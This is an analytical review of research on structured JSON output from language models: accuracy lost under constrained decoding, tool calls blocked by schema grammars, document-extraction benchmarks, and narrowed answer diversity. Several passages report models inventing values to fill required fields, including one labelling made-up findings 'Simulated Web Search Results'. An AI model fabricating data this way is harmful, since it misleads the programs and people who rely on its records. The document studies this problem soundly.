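*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) used synthetic problems with exact answers, so a program could check correctness separately from format. The main test gave 1,000 problems to each of three models: Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and SmolLM2 1.7B. The problems covered two-step arithmetic, joining the last letters of words, tracking who holds a key, true-or-false logic, and choosing the arguments of a tool call. In one condition the prompt asked for JSON, and in another the software enforced a schema with only an answer field.

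Enforcement raised schema validity from 61.5% to 100% and lowered answer accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. This is how the outputs divide when the prompt only asked for JSON:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid record | 12.0% | 49.5% | 61.5% |
| Invalid record | 7.7% | 30.8% | 38.5% |
| Total | 19.7% | 80.3% | 100% |

Without enforcement, 61.5% of outputs were valid, but four-fifths of those were wrong, which the validity score alone does not show. With enforcement, 11.0% of all outputs were valid and right, and 88.9% were valid and wrong. A program that rejects invalid records would therefore have received almost as many right answers as before (11.0% instead of 12.0%) but accepted far more wrong ones. Enforcement would also have removed nearly every chance to retry or ask a person after a parsing failure.

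The one-point drop also combines opposite results for different models. The share of outputs that were valid and correct fell by 6.1 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 12.6 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B. For SmolLM2, Ray's figures imply a rise from about 3% to 18.7%, because the model had rarely put a correct answer in a valid record without the constraint. Ray's measure, the constraint tax, counts any gain as zero, so it omits this improvement.

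When the prompt asked for JSON, 32.2% of answers to the arithmetic problems were correct, but only 3.3% were both correct and in a valid record. Enforcing the schema raised that share to 5.3%, while overall accuracy fell by 27 points.

The enforced schema left no room for working, which probably explains much of this loss. In a smaller test with four models and 20 problems per type, Ray compared several ways of producing the record:

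| Method | Answer accuracy | Valid and right |
|---|---|---|
| JSON requested in the prompt | 31.5% | 24.5% |
| Enforced schema, answer only | 26.8% | 26.8% |
| Enforced schema, reasoning and answer | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Reasoning first, record afterwards | 40.7% | 40.7% |

With a place to reason, the models did better under enforcement than when the prompt merely asked for JSON.

### Valid meetings of the wrong length

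Ray also had Qwen2.5 1.5B turn 200 meeting requests into calendar records. Every record was valid, both when the prompt asked for JSON and when the software enforced the schema, but the share with the right date, time, duration, attendee and topic fell from 91.5% with the prompt to 48.0% with enforcement. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo produced a record with a duration of 180 minutes, which a calendar program would have accepted.

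Of the 104 wrong records under enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong, while records with only a wrong topic fell from seven to none. Lack of room to reason is a poor explanation for the duration errors, because the model only had to copy the duration from the request. Duration was the only field that had to be an integer, so the cause may be how the model or the engine handled that number. Ray did not test this, and repeated only the answer-only schema on a second engine. The results for the two Qwen models replicated there, but SmolLM2's accuracy changed.

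### When a constraint blocks tool calls

Constrained decoding can also stop a model of any size from calling a tool at all. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) tested six open-weight models with 20 to 397 billion parameters on business tasks that required looking up outside information. Without a schema, every model called a tool in every trial. When the server enforced a JSON schema, none did in any trial. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the only closed model tested, called tools in both conditions.

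Li and colleagues traced the cause to the software that ran the Qwen models. These models begin a tool call with a tag that opens with an angle bracket. The JSON grammar blocked that tag at every stage of the record they inspected, so the model could not start a call, no matter how likely it was to do so otherwise. This also explains why neither further training on up to 6,000 examples nor a setting that required a tool call had any effect.

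Some models filled the record with invented findings, and one labelled its text "Simulated Web Search Results". Others returned a field stating that a search was needed. Li and colleagues suggest that models may also prioritize the schema over the action, but their experiment cannot test this while the software blocks the action. Letting the model call its tools first and enforcing the schema in a second request raised the share of sessions with a tool call from 0% to 100%.

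### Does the loss shrink with size?

Ray repeated the answer-only test with Qwen2.5 3B, and accuracy again fell. Reddy and colleagues made a similar comparison on MATH500 with six models, counting a right answer even if its format was wrong. The table combines both sets of results. For Ray's two smallest models, the accuracy with JSON requested is the enforced score plus the reported loss.

| Model | Test | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Share of accuracy lost |
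|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Ray | 14.6% | 2.7% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Reddy | 20.6% | 6.0% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Ray | 31.7% | 11.7% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Reddy | 41.4% | 15.0% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Ray | 39.0% | 23.7% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Reddy | 50.3% | 33.4% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reddy | 71.2% | 43.6% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reddy | 38.0% | 28.6% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Reddy | 70.8% | 47.6% | 33% |

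The smallest models lost most of their right answers, while those with 3 billion parameters or more lost between a quarter and two-fifths. SmolLM2 was an exception and gained accuracy. Results on the two tests were close for the models they share, even though the problems were different. Losses measured in percentage points show no trend with model size, since a model that gets few answers right has few to lose.

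Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the decoder, since asking for JSON without enforcing it lowered scores by at most 5.2 points. But the record in their worked example, like Ray's, has only an answer field. Enforcing such a record prevents the model from writing out its reasoning first, which it can still do when merely asked for the record. The much smaller decoder losses in *The Format Tax* came from formats that included the reasoning.

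Even a large model can lose accuracy under constrained decoding. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) describes the method as a safety net for weaker models, but found that it lowered the first-attempt accuracy of the 405-billion-parameter Hermes 4 from 92.5% to 35.0%.

### Right answers in unusable records

In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) measured how many correct answers a strict JSON parser would reject. They tested GPT-4o and three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K. An answer counted as usable only if it was correct and the whole output was valid JSON with the required fields.

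| Model | Right, free-form | Usable, JSON requested | Usable, JSON enforced | Usable, optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.9% | 44.4% | 52.5% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4% | 0% | 15.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.1% | 74.3% | 32.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 0% | not tested | 95.2% |

Gemma and GPT-4o scored zero in the second column because they enclosed every record in a markdown fence, which the parser rejected, although 88.4% of Gemma's answers and 95.7% of GPT-4o's were right. The paper emphasises that none of the free-form answers were usable, but this is less informative because the prompt for those answers had not asked for JSON.

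The remedy, AloLab, rewrites the prompt automatically:

1. The target model answers a set of practice problems.
2. A program checks each output for valid JSON and a right answer.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks for patterns in the successes and failures and rewrites the prompt.
4. After three rewrites, AloLab keeps the prompt that did best on separate problems.

A rewritten prompt raised Gemma's usable accuracy on the separate problems from 0% to about 80%, mainly by telling it not to put the record in a code block. A line of code that removes the fence would have worked about as well as the final prompt for both Gemma and GPT-4o, judging by how many of their fenced answers were right.

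AloLab fixed many of Llama's failures on MATH, a set of harder problems, by changing the prompt to ask for plain text such as "3/4". The original prompt had suggested LaTeX for fractions and roots, but LaTeX commands start with a backslash, which JSON treats as a special character. In that run, validity rose from 47.4% to 77.9% and usable accuracy from 8.5% to 39.0%.

The method is not always reliable. On MATH, two of the five runs for Qwen2.5 7B settled on a LaTeX format that the answer extractor could not parse. When Galeone and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the weaker Claude 3 Haiku, Llama's average usable accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.2% to 61.0%, and three of the five runs ended below 50%.

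One caveat to the poor results for constrained decoding is that Galeone and colleagues enforced JSON without asking for it in the prompt. More than half of Gemma's outputs were then exact duplicates. When Nguyen and colleagues both requested and enforced JSON, the same model scored 86.7% on GSM8K instead of 15.3%. Without enforcement it scored zero, because only 0.2% of its outputs parsed.

Naming the format in the prompt is not always enough to get accurate answers. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on Last Letter, Llama 3 8B scored only 2.0% when it reasoned inside an enforced JSON record, but 71.3% when a larger model converted its free-form reasoning. Kurt had earlier got 77% from the same model with a prompt that included a solved JSON example.

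### Base and instruction-tuned models

In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) compared five base and six instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They conclude that constrained decoding often helps base models but often makes instruction-tuned models worse at generating text. The table shows results on SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about passages. "Plain prompt" means the software enforced JSON although the prompt was written for free-form answers.

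| Model | Base, free-form | Base, JSON | Base, JSON with plain prompt | Tuned, free-form | Tuned, JSON | Tuned, JSON with plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 42.5% | 59.6% | 37.7% | 75.1% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek | 75.9% | 53.3% | 4.8% | 68.2% | 56.9% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 75.4% | 58.1% | 12.1% | 67.6% | 57.2% | 57.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.7% | 71.5% | 4.6% | 81.1% | 73.7% | 70.9% |
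| OLMo 7B | 72.0% | 38.0% | 14.8% | 59.4% | 50.6% | 17.4% |
| Phi-3 | – | – | – | 72.8% | 63.2% | 70.0% |

These figures only partly support the conclusion. All six instruction-tuned models did worse with JSON, but so did three of the five base models. The average loss was larger for the base models, at 10.0 points compared with 8.3 for the instruction-tuned models. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding certain punctuation, again only two base models improved, and all the instruction-tuned models did worse.

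On a third task, writing short biographies, five of the six instruction-tuned models were more accurate with JSON. They also included fewer facts in most cases. Mistral's average fell from 100 facts to 39, so the constraint may have helped mainly by keeping the text short.

The SQuAD scoring also favours long answers. It counts an answer as right if the correct phrase appears anywhere in the output, which can run to 64 tokens. A base model that keeps writing has more chances to include the phrase. A JSON answer field may remove that advantage without making the model worse at reading.

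Schall and de Melo attribute the losses to JSON forcing models away from the phrasing they would naturally produce. As evidence, they took questions that a model got right in free form and wrong in JSON, and found that the first token of the answer generally had a lower probability in JSON. This fits their explanation but doesn't show that the lower probability caused the errors. A model is likely to be less confident when it is wrong, whatever the format, and a free-form answer may start with a predictable word such as "The".

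Base and instruction-tuned models differ more clearly in the plain-prompt results. When JSON was enforced without adapting the prompt, the base models scored an average of 41 points lower than with an adapted prompt. The instruction-tuned models scored an average of 6 points lower, and OLMo accounted for most of that drop. A base model continues the pattern in its prompt, so solved examples in plain text followed by a forced JSON record give it conflicting signals.

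Adding a reasoning field before the answer lowered the score of all 11 models, the opposite of what Ray found. Reasoning helps less on SQuAD because the answers can be copied from the passage, and the 64-token limit may have cut off some records before the answer. Scores rose as the number of solved examples in the prompt increased to nine, more steeply with constrained decoding than with free-form answers.

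## Extracting data from documents

A program may need particular values from a long document, such as a 200-page contract or a meeting transcript, put in particular places. When a record has hundreds of values, even the strongest models have many chances to make mistakes. In tests published in 2026, some very large records never passed the schema check. Wrong, missing and invented values were common in the records that passed, and many of these errors followed a pattern.

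### Validity and the size of the record

Contextual AI's *ExtractBench*, by Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, contains 35 PDFs and 12,867 ground-truth values. Human annotators spent about 68 hours producing the values, including 56 hours on seven sets of company accounts. Ferguson and colleagues gave each PDF to six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, included the schema in the prompt, and requested only JSON.

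| Document | Fields in schema | Average pages | Average length of ground truth | Valid records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 12 | 3 | 3,400 tokens | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Credit agreements | 13 | 137 | 900 tokens | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Research papers | 16 | 42 | 25,400 tokens | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| Résumés | 31 | 3 | 3,200 tokens | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Company accounts | 369 | 60 | 24,400 tokens | 0 of 42 (0%) |

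The paper identifies the number of fields as the main predictor of failure, but the length of the record seems to matter at least as much. The schema for research papers has only 16 fields, but its lists often hold more than 100 citations, and most outputs failed. The company accounts have both the most fields and very long records, so this test cannot separate the two causes. The results for credit agreements look worse than they should because Anthropic's service rejected the long PDFs, while the other four models returned a valid record every time.

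The models may also have read some of the company accounts correctly, despite scoring 0% on them. In 20 of the 42 attempts, the output had a stray comma before a closing brace, which a strict parser rejects but a simple repair step could remove. Another 19 outputs were empty. Ferguson and colleagues did not score the values in the outputs with stray commas, so the number of correct values is unknown.

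### Matching values and lists

In this benchmark, the schema specifies how to compare each field with the ground truth. An identifier has to match exactly, an amount can differ by up to 0.1%, and a judge model decides whether "ABC Corp" and "ABC Corporation" are the same borrower. A field counts as omitted if the ground truth has a value and the output lacks the field, and as invented if the ground truth is null and the output has a value.

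For lists, the judge model first pairs returned items with the expected items they correspond to. Any expected item left over is an omission, and any returned item left over is spurious. The scorer then compares the fields within each pair.

Suppose an invoice lists paper, toner, staples, envelopes and pens, and a model returns paper, toner, stapler and envelopes. Three of the four returned items are correct, and three of the five expected items appear in the output.

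| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match of the whole list | lists differ | 0% |
| Precision | 3 ÷ 4 | 75% |
| Recall | 3 ÷ 5 | 60% |
| F1 | 2 × 3 ÷ (4 + 5) | 67% |
| F1, accepting near-identical spelling | 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 5) | 89% |

The last row follows from one of the benchmark's matching rules, which accepts text that is at least 80% similar. "Stapler" would pass for "staples", a different product, because only one of the seven letters differs. A rule that allows for typing errors in names can therefore accept real errors in other fields.

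Singh and colleagues compare lists by position and can be much stricter about a missing item. For their text records, they set value accuracy to zero when the output's fields and list positions match the expected ones with an F1 below 95%. A record containing only a five-item list would therefore get a value accuracy of zero if one item were missing, even if the other four were right.

### What the 4.6% measures

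The most quoted result from Contextual AI's benchmark is a pass rate of 4.6%. This is the share of schema-field checks that models passed, not the share of the 12,867 values they got right. Each document contributes one check per schema field, even if the field contains a list of many items. That makes 3,086 checks per model and 18,516 for all six models, of which 844 passed.

Every field in an invalid record counts as a failure. The company accounts make up 15,498 of the checks, and the pass rate without those accounts is 28.0%. For credit agreements, the four models that could open the files passed 84% of the checks.

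The paper also gives an accuracy of 72.9% for valid records alone. Ferguson and colleagues warn that these were mostly the easier documents, so the models might do worse on the rest even if the formatting were fixed. It is also unclear which fields the 72.9% counts. The 107 valid records cover 1,874 schema fields, and 844 passes would be only 45% of those, so the figure must leave some fields out, perhaps those inside lists.

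### The same documents with enforced schemas

Constrained decoding should prevent stray commas, so Ferguson and colleagues repeated the test with each provider's structured output mode. Overall validity fell from 51% to 37%, largely because the services rejected some of the schemas. All three providers rejected the résumé schema, which had produced valid records 62% of the time when it was only in the prompt. The Claude models returned valid records only for sports results, and validity for the company accounts stayed at zero.

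The paper also reports a loss of accuracy where a provider did accept the schema. The detailed pass rates are more mixed:

| Model | Credit agreements, prompt only | Credit agreements, enforced | Research papers, prompt only | Research papers, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9% | 70.0% | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | 83.1% | 6.2% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 83.8% | 47.9% | 54.2% |
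| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.6% | 88.5% | 5.2% | 9.4% |

The main evidence of lost accuracy is GPT-5's drop of 22 checks out of 130 on credit agreements. Two invalid records out of ten would be enough to cause it. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that following the grammar may compete with the model's attention to the document, but they did not test this. On research papers, all four models did better with enforcement. The paper's total for that column, 14.7%, appears to be an arithmetic error, since averaging the six models gives 24.5%, up from 20.8% with the prompt alone.

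A developer with a large schema should therefore first check that the provider accepts it. Splitting the schema into smaller ones might help, though Ferguson and colleagues leave that for future work.

### Valid records with wrong values

Formatting was a much smaller problem in the Structured Output Benchmark, whose schemas typically have four or five top-level fields. Singh and colleagues tested 21 models on three kinds of source: Wikipedia passages, PDFs and recorded meetings. They supplied all of them as text, including a transcript for each meeting, so that a model's ability to read images or understand speech would not affect the results. These are the best results for each source:

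| Source | Records | Average length | Best model | Schema validity | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 5,000 | 919 tokens | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% |
| PDFs | 209 | 527 tokens | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% |
| Meetings | 115 | 7,373 tokens | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% |

No model ranked first on more than one source. GPT-5.4 came third on the Wikipedia passages and ninth on the PDFs, so a developer cannot safely use results on one kind of document to choose a model for another.

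Part of the gap between validity and accuracy comes from strict scoring. A model that returned "First of December" got no credit because the ground truth was "December 1st". Answers about meetings are often short descriptions, which two people could word differently. On a measure that gives credit for shared words, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.4% on meetings. Other answers were actually wrong, as when a speaker in one meeting gave a processing time of around 30 minutes and a model returned "A bit more than real time".

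When Singh and colleagues enforced the schema with three models on the meetings, value accuracy changed little, by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. GPT-5.4's validity fell from 86.9% to 80.8%, perhaps because the 2,048-token output limit cut some records short.

### The prompt and the choice of model

Tenckhoff and colleagues concluded that the prompting strategy matters more than the size of the model. They had 22 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, extract records from 995 synthetic emails, such as sick-leave notices and support requests. They compared five ways of asking, and counted results over all the models:

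| Schema and example in prompt | Enforcement | Perfect records | Failed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | JSON mode | 2,271 | 726 |
| No | Full schema | 6,129 | 135 |
| Yes | JSON mode | 6,800 | 445 |
| Yes | Full schema | 7,646 | 18 |
| Yes | None | 7,791 | 1,597 |

The first row makes strategy look more important than it is, because the model was not given the field names in that condition. The other four rows differ much less. By comparison, with the schema only in the prompt, the smallest Gemma 3 model returned 98 perfect records and the largest returned more than 500.

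Above the smallest sizes, however, extra parameters helped less. Qwen3 1.7B had the same overall score as Qwen3 32B, and DeepSeek-R1 32B scored below its 7B version. The best strategy also depended on the model. Phi-3 3.8B hardly ever returned a perfect record when the schema was only in the prompt, but returned 298 perfect records when the software also enforced it. Trying several strategies on the chosen model takes little effort, and for a small model it may help as much as switching to a larger one.

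According to Singh and colleagues, the University of Waterloo's StructEval benchmark tests 18 formats across 44 types of task, and OpenAI's o1-mini averaged only 75.58 out of 100 on it. The benchmark mostly checks syntax and keywords, so it is less informative about whether values match a source document.

### Omitted items

The emails in Tenckhoff and colleagues' test contained a value for every field in the schema. Real documents often lack some of these values, and the resulting errors tend to go in one direction.

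In the simplest case, a model stops partway through a long table and omits the remaining items. This always makes the list too short, so a program that adds up the amounts gets too low a total. LlamaIndex's first benchmark found that commercial models often cut lists short. In that benchmark, Zhang and colleagues told coding agents to list every relevant row, never to merge rows, and to write a script for large tables. A script can copy a thousand rows without the model generating each one.

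A blank in a single field is hard to interpret. For some optional manufacturing steps, *HUGO-CS* addressed this by adding a yes-or-no field for whether the step took place. If the model answered no, the step's missing details could be treated as truly empty.

### Invented values in required fields

Models also fill required fields when the source has no answer. Usman found this with social media posts whose replies were missing, and repeated the test with support tickets. Each ticket included details such as priority and number of earlier contacts, along with a note that nobody had transcribed the customer's call. The schema required the customer's sentiment, a list of complaints and a representative quote.

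GPT-5.5 invented a sentiment in all 20 trials, usually "frustrated". It invented complaints in 3 trials and a quote in none. A model can write "no quote available" in a text field, but not in a field with a fixed set of options. When Usman supplied the transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly.

The Claude models invented nothing about the untranscribed calls. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in ordinary text. Claude Opus 4.8 returned a small JSON record of its own with the status "insufficient_data", which a program could recognise and use to send the ticket to a person. But Sonnet 4.6 had invented the crowd's reaction to the social media posts in 90% of trials, so a model that doesn't invent data with one schema may still do so with another.

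The open-weight models mostly ignored the "insufficient evidence" option both when asked for JSON and under constrained decoding. In Usman's 200 trials of constrained decoding with five of these models, no model used that option or null for the crowd's sentiment, the themes of the replies or the sample reaction. The models did use the option 12 times for the level of controversy, so the decoding software was not blocking it.

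Some developers tell the model what to enter when a required field has no answer and the schema does not allow null. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, tells the model to use the schema's default if there is one, and otherwise a hash sign for text or the first permitted value for a field with fixed options. The hash sign is easy to recognise later, but the first permitted value looks like a real answer. If a list of sentiments starts with "positive", every missing sentiment becomes "positive", and a count of the results will overstate the number of satisfied customers.

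### A receipt schema and a picture of an elephant

A schema may also have no way to report that the whole document is wrong. Lijin, in *Structured Outputs Create False Confidence*, a post from December 2025, asks what happens when someone submits a picture of an elephant to software that reads receipts. Lijin's schema requires the shop's name, a date, a total, a currency and a list of items. None of them may be null. Lijin shows no model output for the elephant, but this record would satisfy the schema:

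```
{"establishment_name": "", "date": "", "total": 0, "currency": "", "items": []}
```

When the input is an image of an elephant instead of a receipt, a record with a total of zero is about the most accurate answer available, but it still reports a total where none exists. The program receiving the record cannot distinguish this case from an unreadable receipt. A model more prone to fabrication could fill in a plausible shop and price, and that record would also pass.

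The schema could instead allow either a receipt or an error with a short explanation. It could also let the total be null, for a real receipt whose total has been torn off. Lijin objects that developers cannot list every possible error in advance, but a single free-text error field would address much of this problem. Lijin also objects that a prompt that emphasizes errors makes a model report more of them, but the post gives no evidence for this.

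Lijin's post recommends parsing free-form answers over constrained decoding. Lijin works for BoundaryML, which makes software for such parsing. The post's main example is a receipt for 0.46 units of bananas at $0.69 each. With an enforced schema, GPT-5.2 returned a quantity of 1 and a price of $0.32. In free form, it returned the right figures. But only the free-form prompt asked the model to explain its reasoning, so the example does not show that enforcement caused the error.

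### Telling a model not to guess

In September 2026, Earn Honest Dollar, an online marketplace for AI agents, tested how often newer models return null when they should. The test, described in *Calling the AI bluff*, used pairs of synthetic web pages that differed by one row. Only one page in each pair contained the answer, but both contained a decoy. For example, a page without a current price still showed "Was $493.00".

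The 16 models invented 70.7% of the missing values when the prompt did not mention the problem. When it told them to use null for anything not on the page and not to guess, the figure fell to 20.2%. Without the instruction, all 16 gave $493 as the price. With it, one did. These are some of the results, out of 36 missing values:

| Model | Invented, no instruction | Invented, with instruction |
|---|---|---|
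| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 | 5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26 | 13 |
| Solar Pro 4 | 35 | 19 |

Each model had only one run, on pages designed to mislead, so the rates will not apply to ordinary websites. Every model improved, however, so the direction of the effect is clear. The instruction told models that they could return null and that they must not guess, so the test cannot show which part helped more.

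Usman found that an instruction not to guess made no difference to four of six models, including GPT-5.5, when the schema had required fields and no option for missing evidence. Such an instruction therefore seems to need a schema that lets the model mark evidence as missing.

### Results with the strongest models of late 2026

By late 2026, the leading systems scored above 95% on the main measures of most existing extraction benchmarks. LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses harder documents. It has 100 synthetic PDFs with 144,141 expected values, many of which depend on a definition elsewhere in the document, a calculation or a diagram.

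The researchers tested 18 systems, mostly coding agents, which can open the file, run scripts and revise the record, and commercial extraction services. These were the top three:

| System | Documents with no errors | Average F1 for values | Cost per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 61 of 100 | 93.1% | $0.41 |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 59 of 100 | 96.3% | $0.95 |
| LlamaExtract, highest setting | 56 of 100 | 92.7% | $0.37 |

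LlamaExtract is LlamaIndex's own product. The researchers also kept documents that pilot systems had failed on, so the results do not show how often these systems make errors on ordinary paperwork.

On the documents with relational diagrams, which had 117 values each on average, GPT-6 Astra had an F1 of 98.0%, and 80% of the documents had no errors. Only about 9% would have had none if the errors had been scattered at random, so they must have been concentrated in a few documents.

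Misreading one rule can cause a cluster of errors. In one benchmark example, an investment report is followed by several amendments, the last of which replaces all the earlier tables. A system that copies the original table gets 308 of 3,986 fields wrong. In a report on broadcast audiences, missing the cap on a single row makes 21 of 35 totals wrong. The wrong values would all have the right type and look plausible, and many would appear somewhere in the document.

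### Checks and votes

Since a schema check cannot catch such errors, developers add other checks. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* (2026) compared six of them, including voting among several answers and asking a model to correct its own work. These two methods only withheld doubtful records and did not recover accuracy.

Withholding records can raise measured accuracy while reducing the number of correct records the program receives. Suppose a model extracts data from 100 invoices and gets 80 right. A check then withholds 20 records, 14 wrong and 6 right. Of the remaining 80, 74 are right, so accuracy rises from 80% to 92.5%. But the firm has 74 correct records instead of 80, and someone has to deal with the 20 withheld. InfoQ therefore recommends tracking the yield, the share of all inputs that end in a usable record.

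Voting works best against random errors. If a model gets a field wrong 20% of the time, independently on each attempt, the majority of three attempts is wrong at most about 10% of the time. If it mistakes "Was $493.00" for the current price on every attempt, all three votes agree on the wrong price. Voting helped with option letters in an earlier case because the developers reordered the options between votes, so the bias no longer favoured the same answer each time, but there is no equally simple way to vary a document.

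Different systems may make different errors, which makes voting between them more useful. In *ExtractBench Pro*, the best system extracted 61 of the 100 documents perfectly, while 84 were extracted perfectly by at least one of the top three. Choosing between the three systems' records could therefore get at most 84 documents right, and a program without the ground truth would often be unable to determine which record to choose.

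Checking against the source works better for invented values. In the web page test, Earn an Honest Dollar asked GPT-6 Luna whether the page supported each returned value. Luna rejected 38 of 49 invented values and none of 47 correct ones. Replacing a rejected value with null can also repair the record, since null is the right answer when the page lacks the field. But checking returned values cannot find list items missing from the output.

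Asking a model for the location of each value in the document can make its output easier to check, though models often omit the location for values they had to calculate. In *ExtractBench Pro*, GPT-6 Astra's F1 fell from 96.3% to 72.2% when a value counted only if its location was also correct.

InfoQ found that looking values up with ordinary software improved reliability more than adding layers of checks. Microsoft took a similar approach in an industrial project. *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) reports that all of the prototype's outputs were valid JSON, but none met the project's full data requirements. The engineers found that the model was regenerating fields that already existed in the input. In the new design, software copies those fields and puts the events in order, and the model handles only matters of judgement. The share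 of outputs that met the requirements rose from 0% to 100%. A severity rating copied this way cannot change, but the method works only if software can find the field in the input, so a scanned contract would still need a model to read it.

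## Default answers when many answers are valid

A request such as "Name a tree" has hundreds of right answers, but a model's replies can still be biased. If the model says "oak" almost every time, software that needs varied answers will keep getting the same one. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Tapan Parikh of Cornell Tech found that models, on average, chose popular answers even more often when asked for JSON than in ordinary chat.

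### Measuring bias without ground truth

When a question has a right answer, as in the tests of option letters, bias appears as a pattern in the errors. Here there are no errors to count, so Parikh compared each model's answers with those of the other models. The measure, answer-choice surprisal, is higher for rarer answers. Ignoring a small correction, an answer that makes up half of the other models' replies has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one that makes up a quarter has 2 bits. The full formula is:

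```
surprisal = −log2((c + 1) ÷ (n + v))

c = number of times the other models gave this answer
n = number of answers from the other models
v = number of different answers, including this model's own
```

Adding 1 to the count prevents an answer that no other model gave from having an infinite surprisal.

Suppose the other models return the name of a tree 100 times: "oak" 90 times, "maple" 6 times and "willow" 4 times. The model being tested returns "oak" three times and "baobab" once, so there are four different answers across all the models. The surprisal of "oak" is −log2(91 ÷ 104) = 0.19 bits, and that of "baobab" is −log2(1 ÷ 104) = 6.70 bits. The tested model's average surprisal is 1.82 bits. If it had returned "oak" all four times, the average would have been 0.18 bits.

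A low score means that a model answers like other models, which may all share the same bias. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), a larger study of 105 models in ordinary chat, therefore also compared models with people. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' tree answers, but only 31% of people in a US study named it first. The top answer was more dominant among models than among people in 18 of 20 categories. The comparison is rough because the people were undergraduates in about 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could.

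A high surprisal score does not mean that a model gives varied answers, because a model that always said "baobab" would also score very high.

### The same prompts in six formats

The 44-model study used 31 prompts. Thirty named a category, such as a tree, a fruit or a cheese, and the other was "Pick a word". Each model answered each prompt four times in each format. The chat version ended with "Reply with one word only", and the other versions replaced that sentence with a request for a format such as JSON. Parikh compared each model's answers only with other models' answers in the same format.

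| Format | Example answer | Change in mean surprisal | Statistically significant | Share of "serendipity" for "Pick a word" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | oak | – | – | 41% |
| JSON | `{"word": "oak"}` | −0.22 bits | yes | 64% |
| XML | `<word>oak</word>` | −0.23 bits | yes | 59% |
| YAML | `word: oak` | −0.09 bits | no | 65% |
| CSV | "word" on one line, "oak" on the next | −0.09 bits | no | 52% |
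| Square brackets | `[oak]` | +0.13 bits | yes | 41% |

The changes in surprisal cover only models that followed the format at least 90% of the time. Without this rule, formatting failures could look like originality. IBM's Granite, for example, produced valid CSV only about 1% of the time, and its surprisal appeared to rise by 1.49 bits.

Across all 44 models, mean surprisal fell from 1.80 bits in chat to 1.58 bits in JSON. This drop of 0.22 bits means a typical answer became about 16% more common among the other models' answers. The drop was larger for "Pick a word", where the number of different words also fell from 52 to 36.

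Asking for JSON mostly made the favourite answers from chat more common. The most common answer stayed the same for 28 of the 31 prompts, and less than 4% of JSON answers were words that no model had given in chat. The three favourites that changed had been weak in chat. For insects, the favourite changed from "ant", with 43% of chat answers, to "butterfly", with 60% of JSON answers.

Six of the 44 models changed significantly when tested individually, all towards more common answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed most, from 2.63 to 1.32 bits, followed by GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Parikh estimated that the tendency of unusually high scores to fall when a test is repeated would account for only 0.05 bits of DeepSeek's drop. With four answers per prompt, the study could easily have missed smaller changes in the other 38 models.

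A model's score can also change when only the other models' answers change. Llama 4 Maverick's surprisal rose by 0.56 bits in JSON, although it changed its answers less than the typical model did. The other models had moved towards the common answers, which made its unusual ones rarer by comparison.

Individual models repeated themselves only slightly more in JSON, with the ratio of different answers to replies falling from 0.42 to 0.39. The narrowing therefore came mainly from different models giving the same answers. This also makes it unlikely that providers had simply lowered the temperature, which controls how random sampling is, for JSON requests.

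### Defaults that depend on the format

Some models have a default answer that differs from the most common one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for instance, regularly answers gouda when asked to name a cheese. Parikh found 144 such defaults in chat and tested each again with 20 replies in chat and 20 in JSON. The answers changed significantly in 76 cases, and the model switched to the most common answer in 29% of the 144.

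Asking for JSON can also produce a default answer that is absent from chat. When asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 returned "cerulean" every time in JSON but never in chat. When asked for an occupation, it returned "carpenter" in 90% of JSON replies and never in chat. "Cerulean" is a much less common answer than "blue", so a format request can also move a model away from the consensus.

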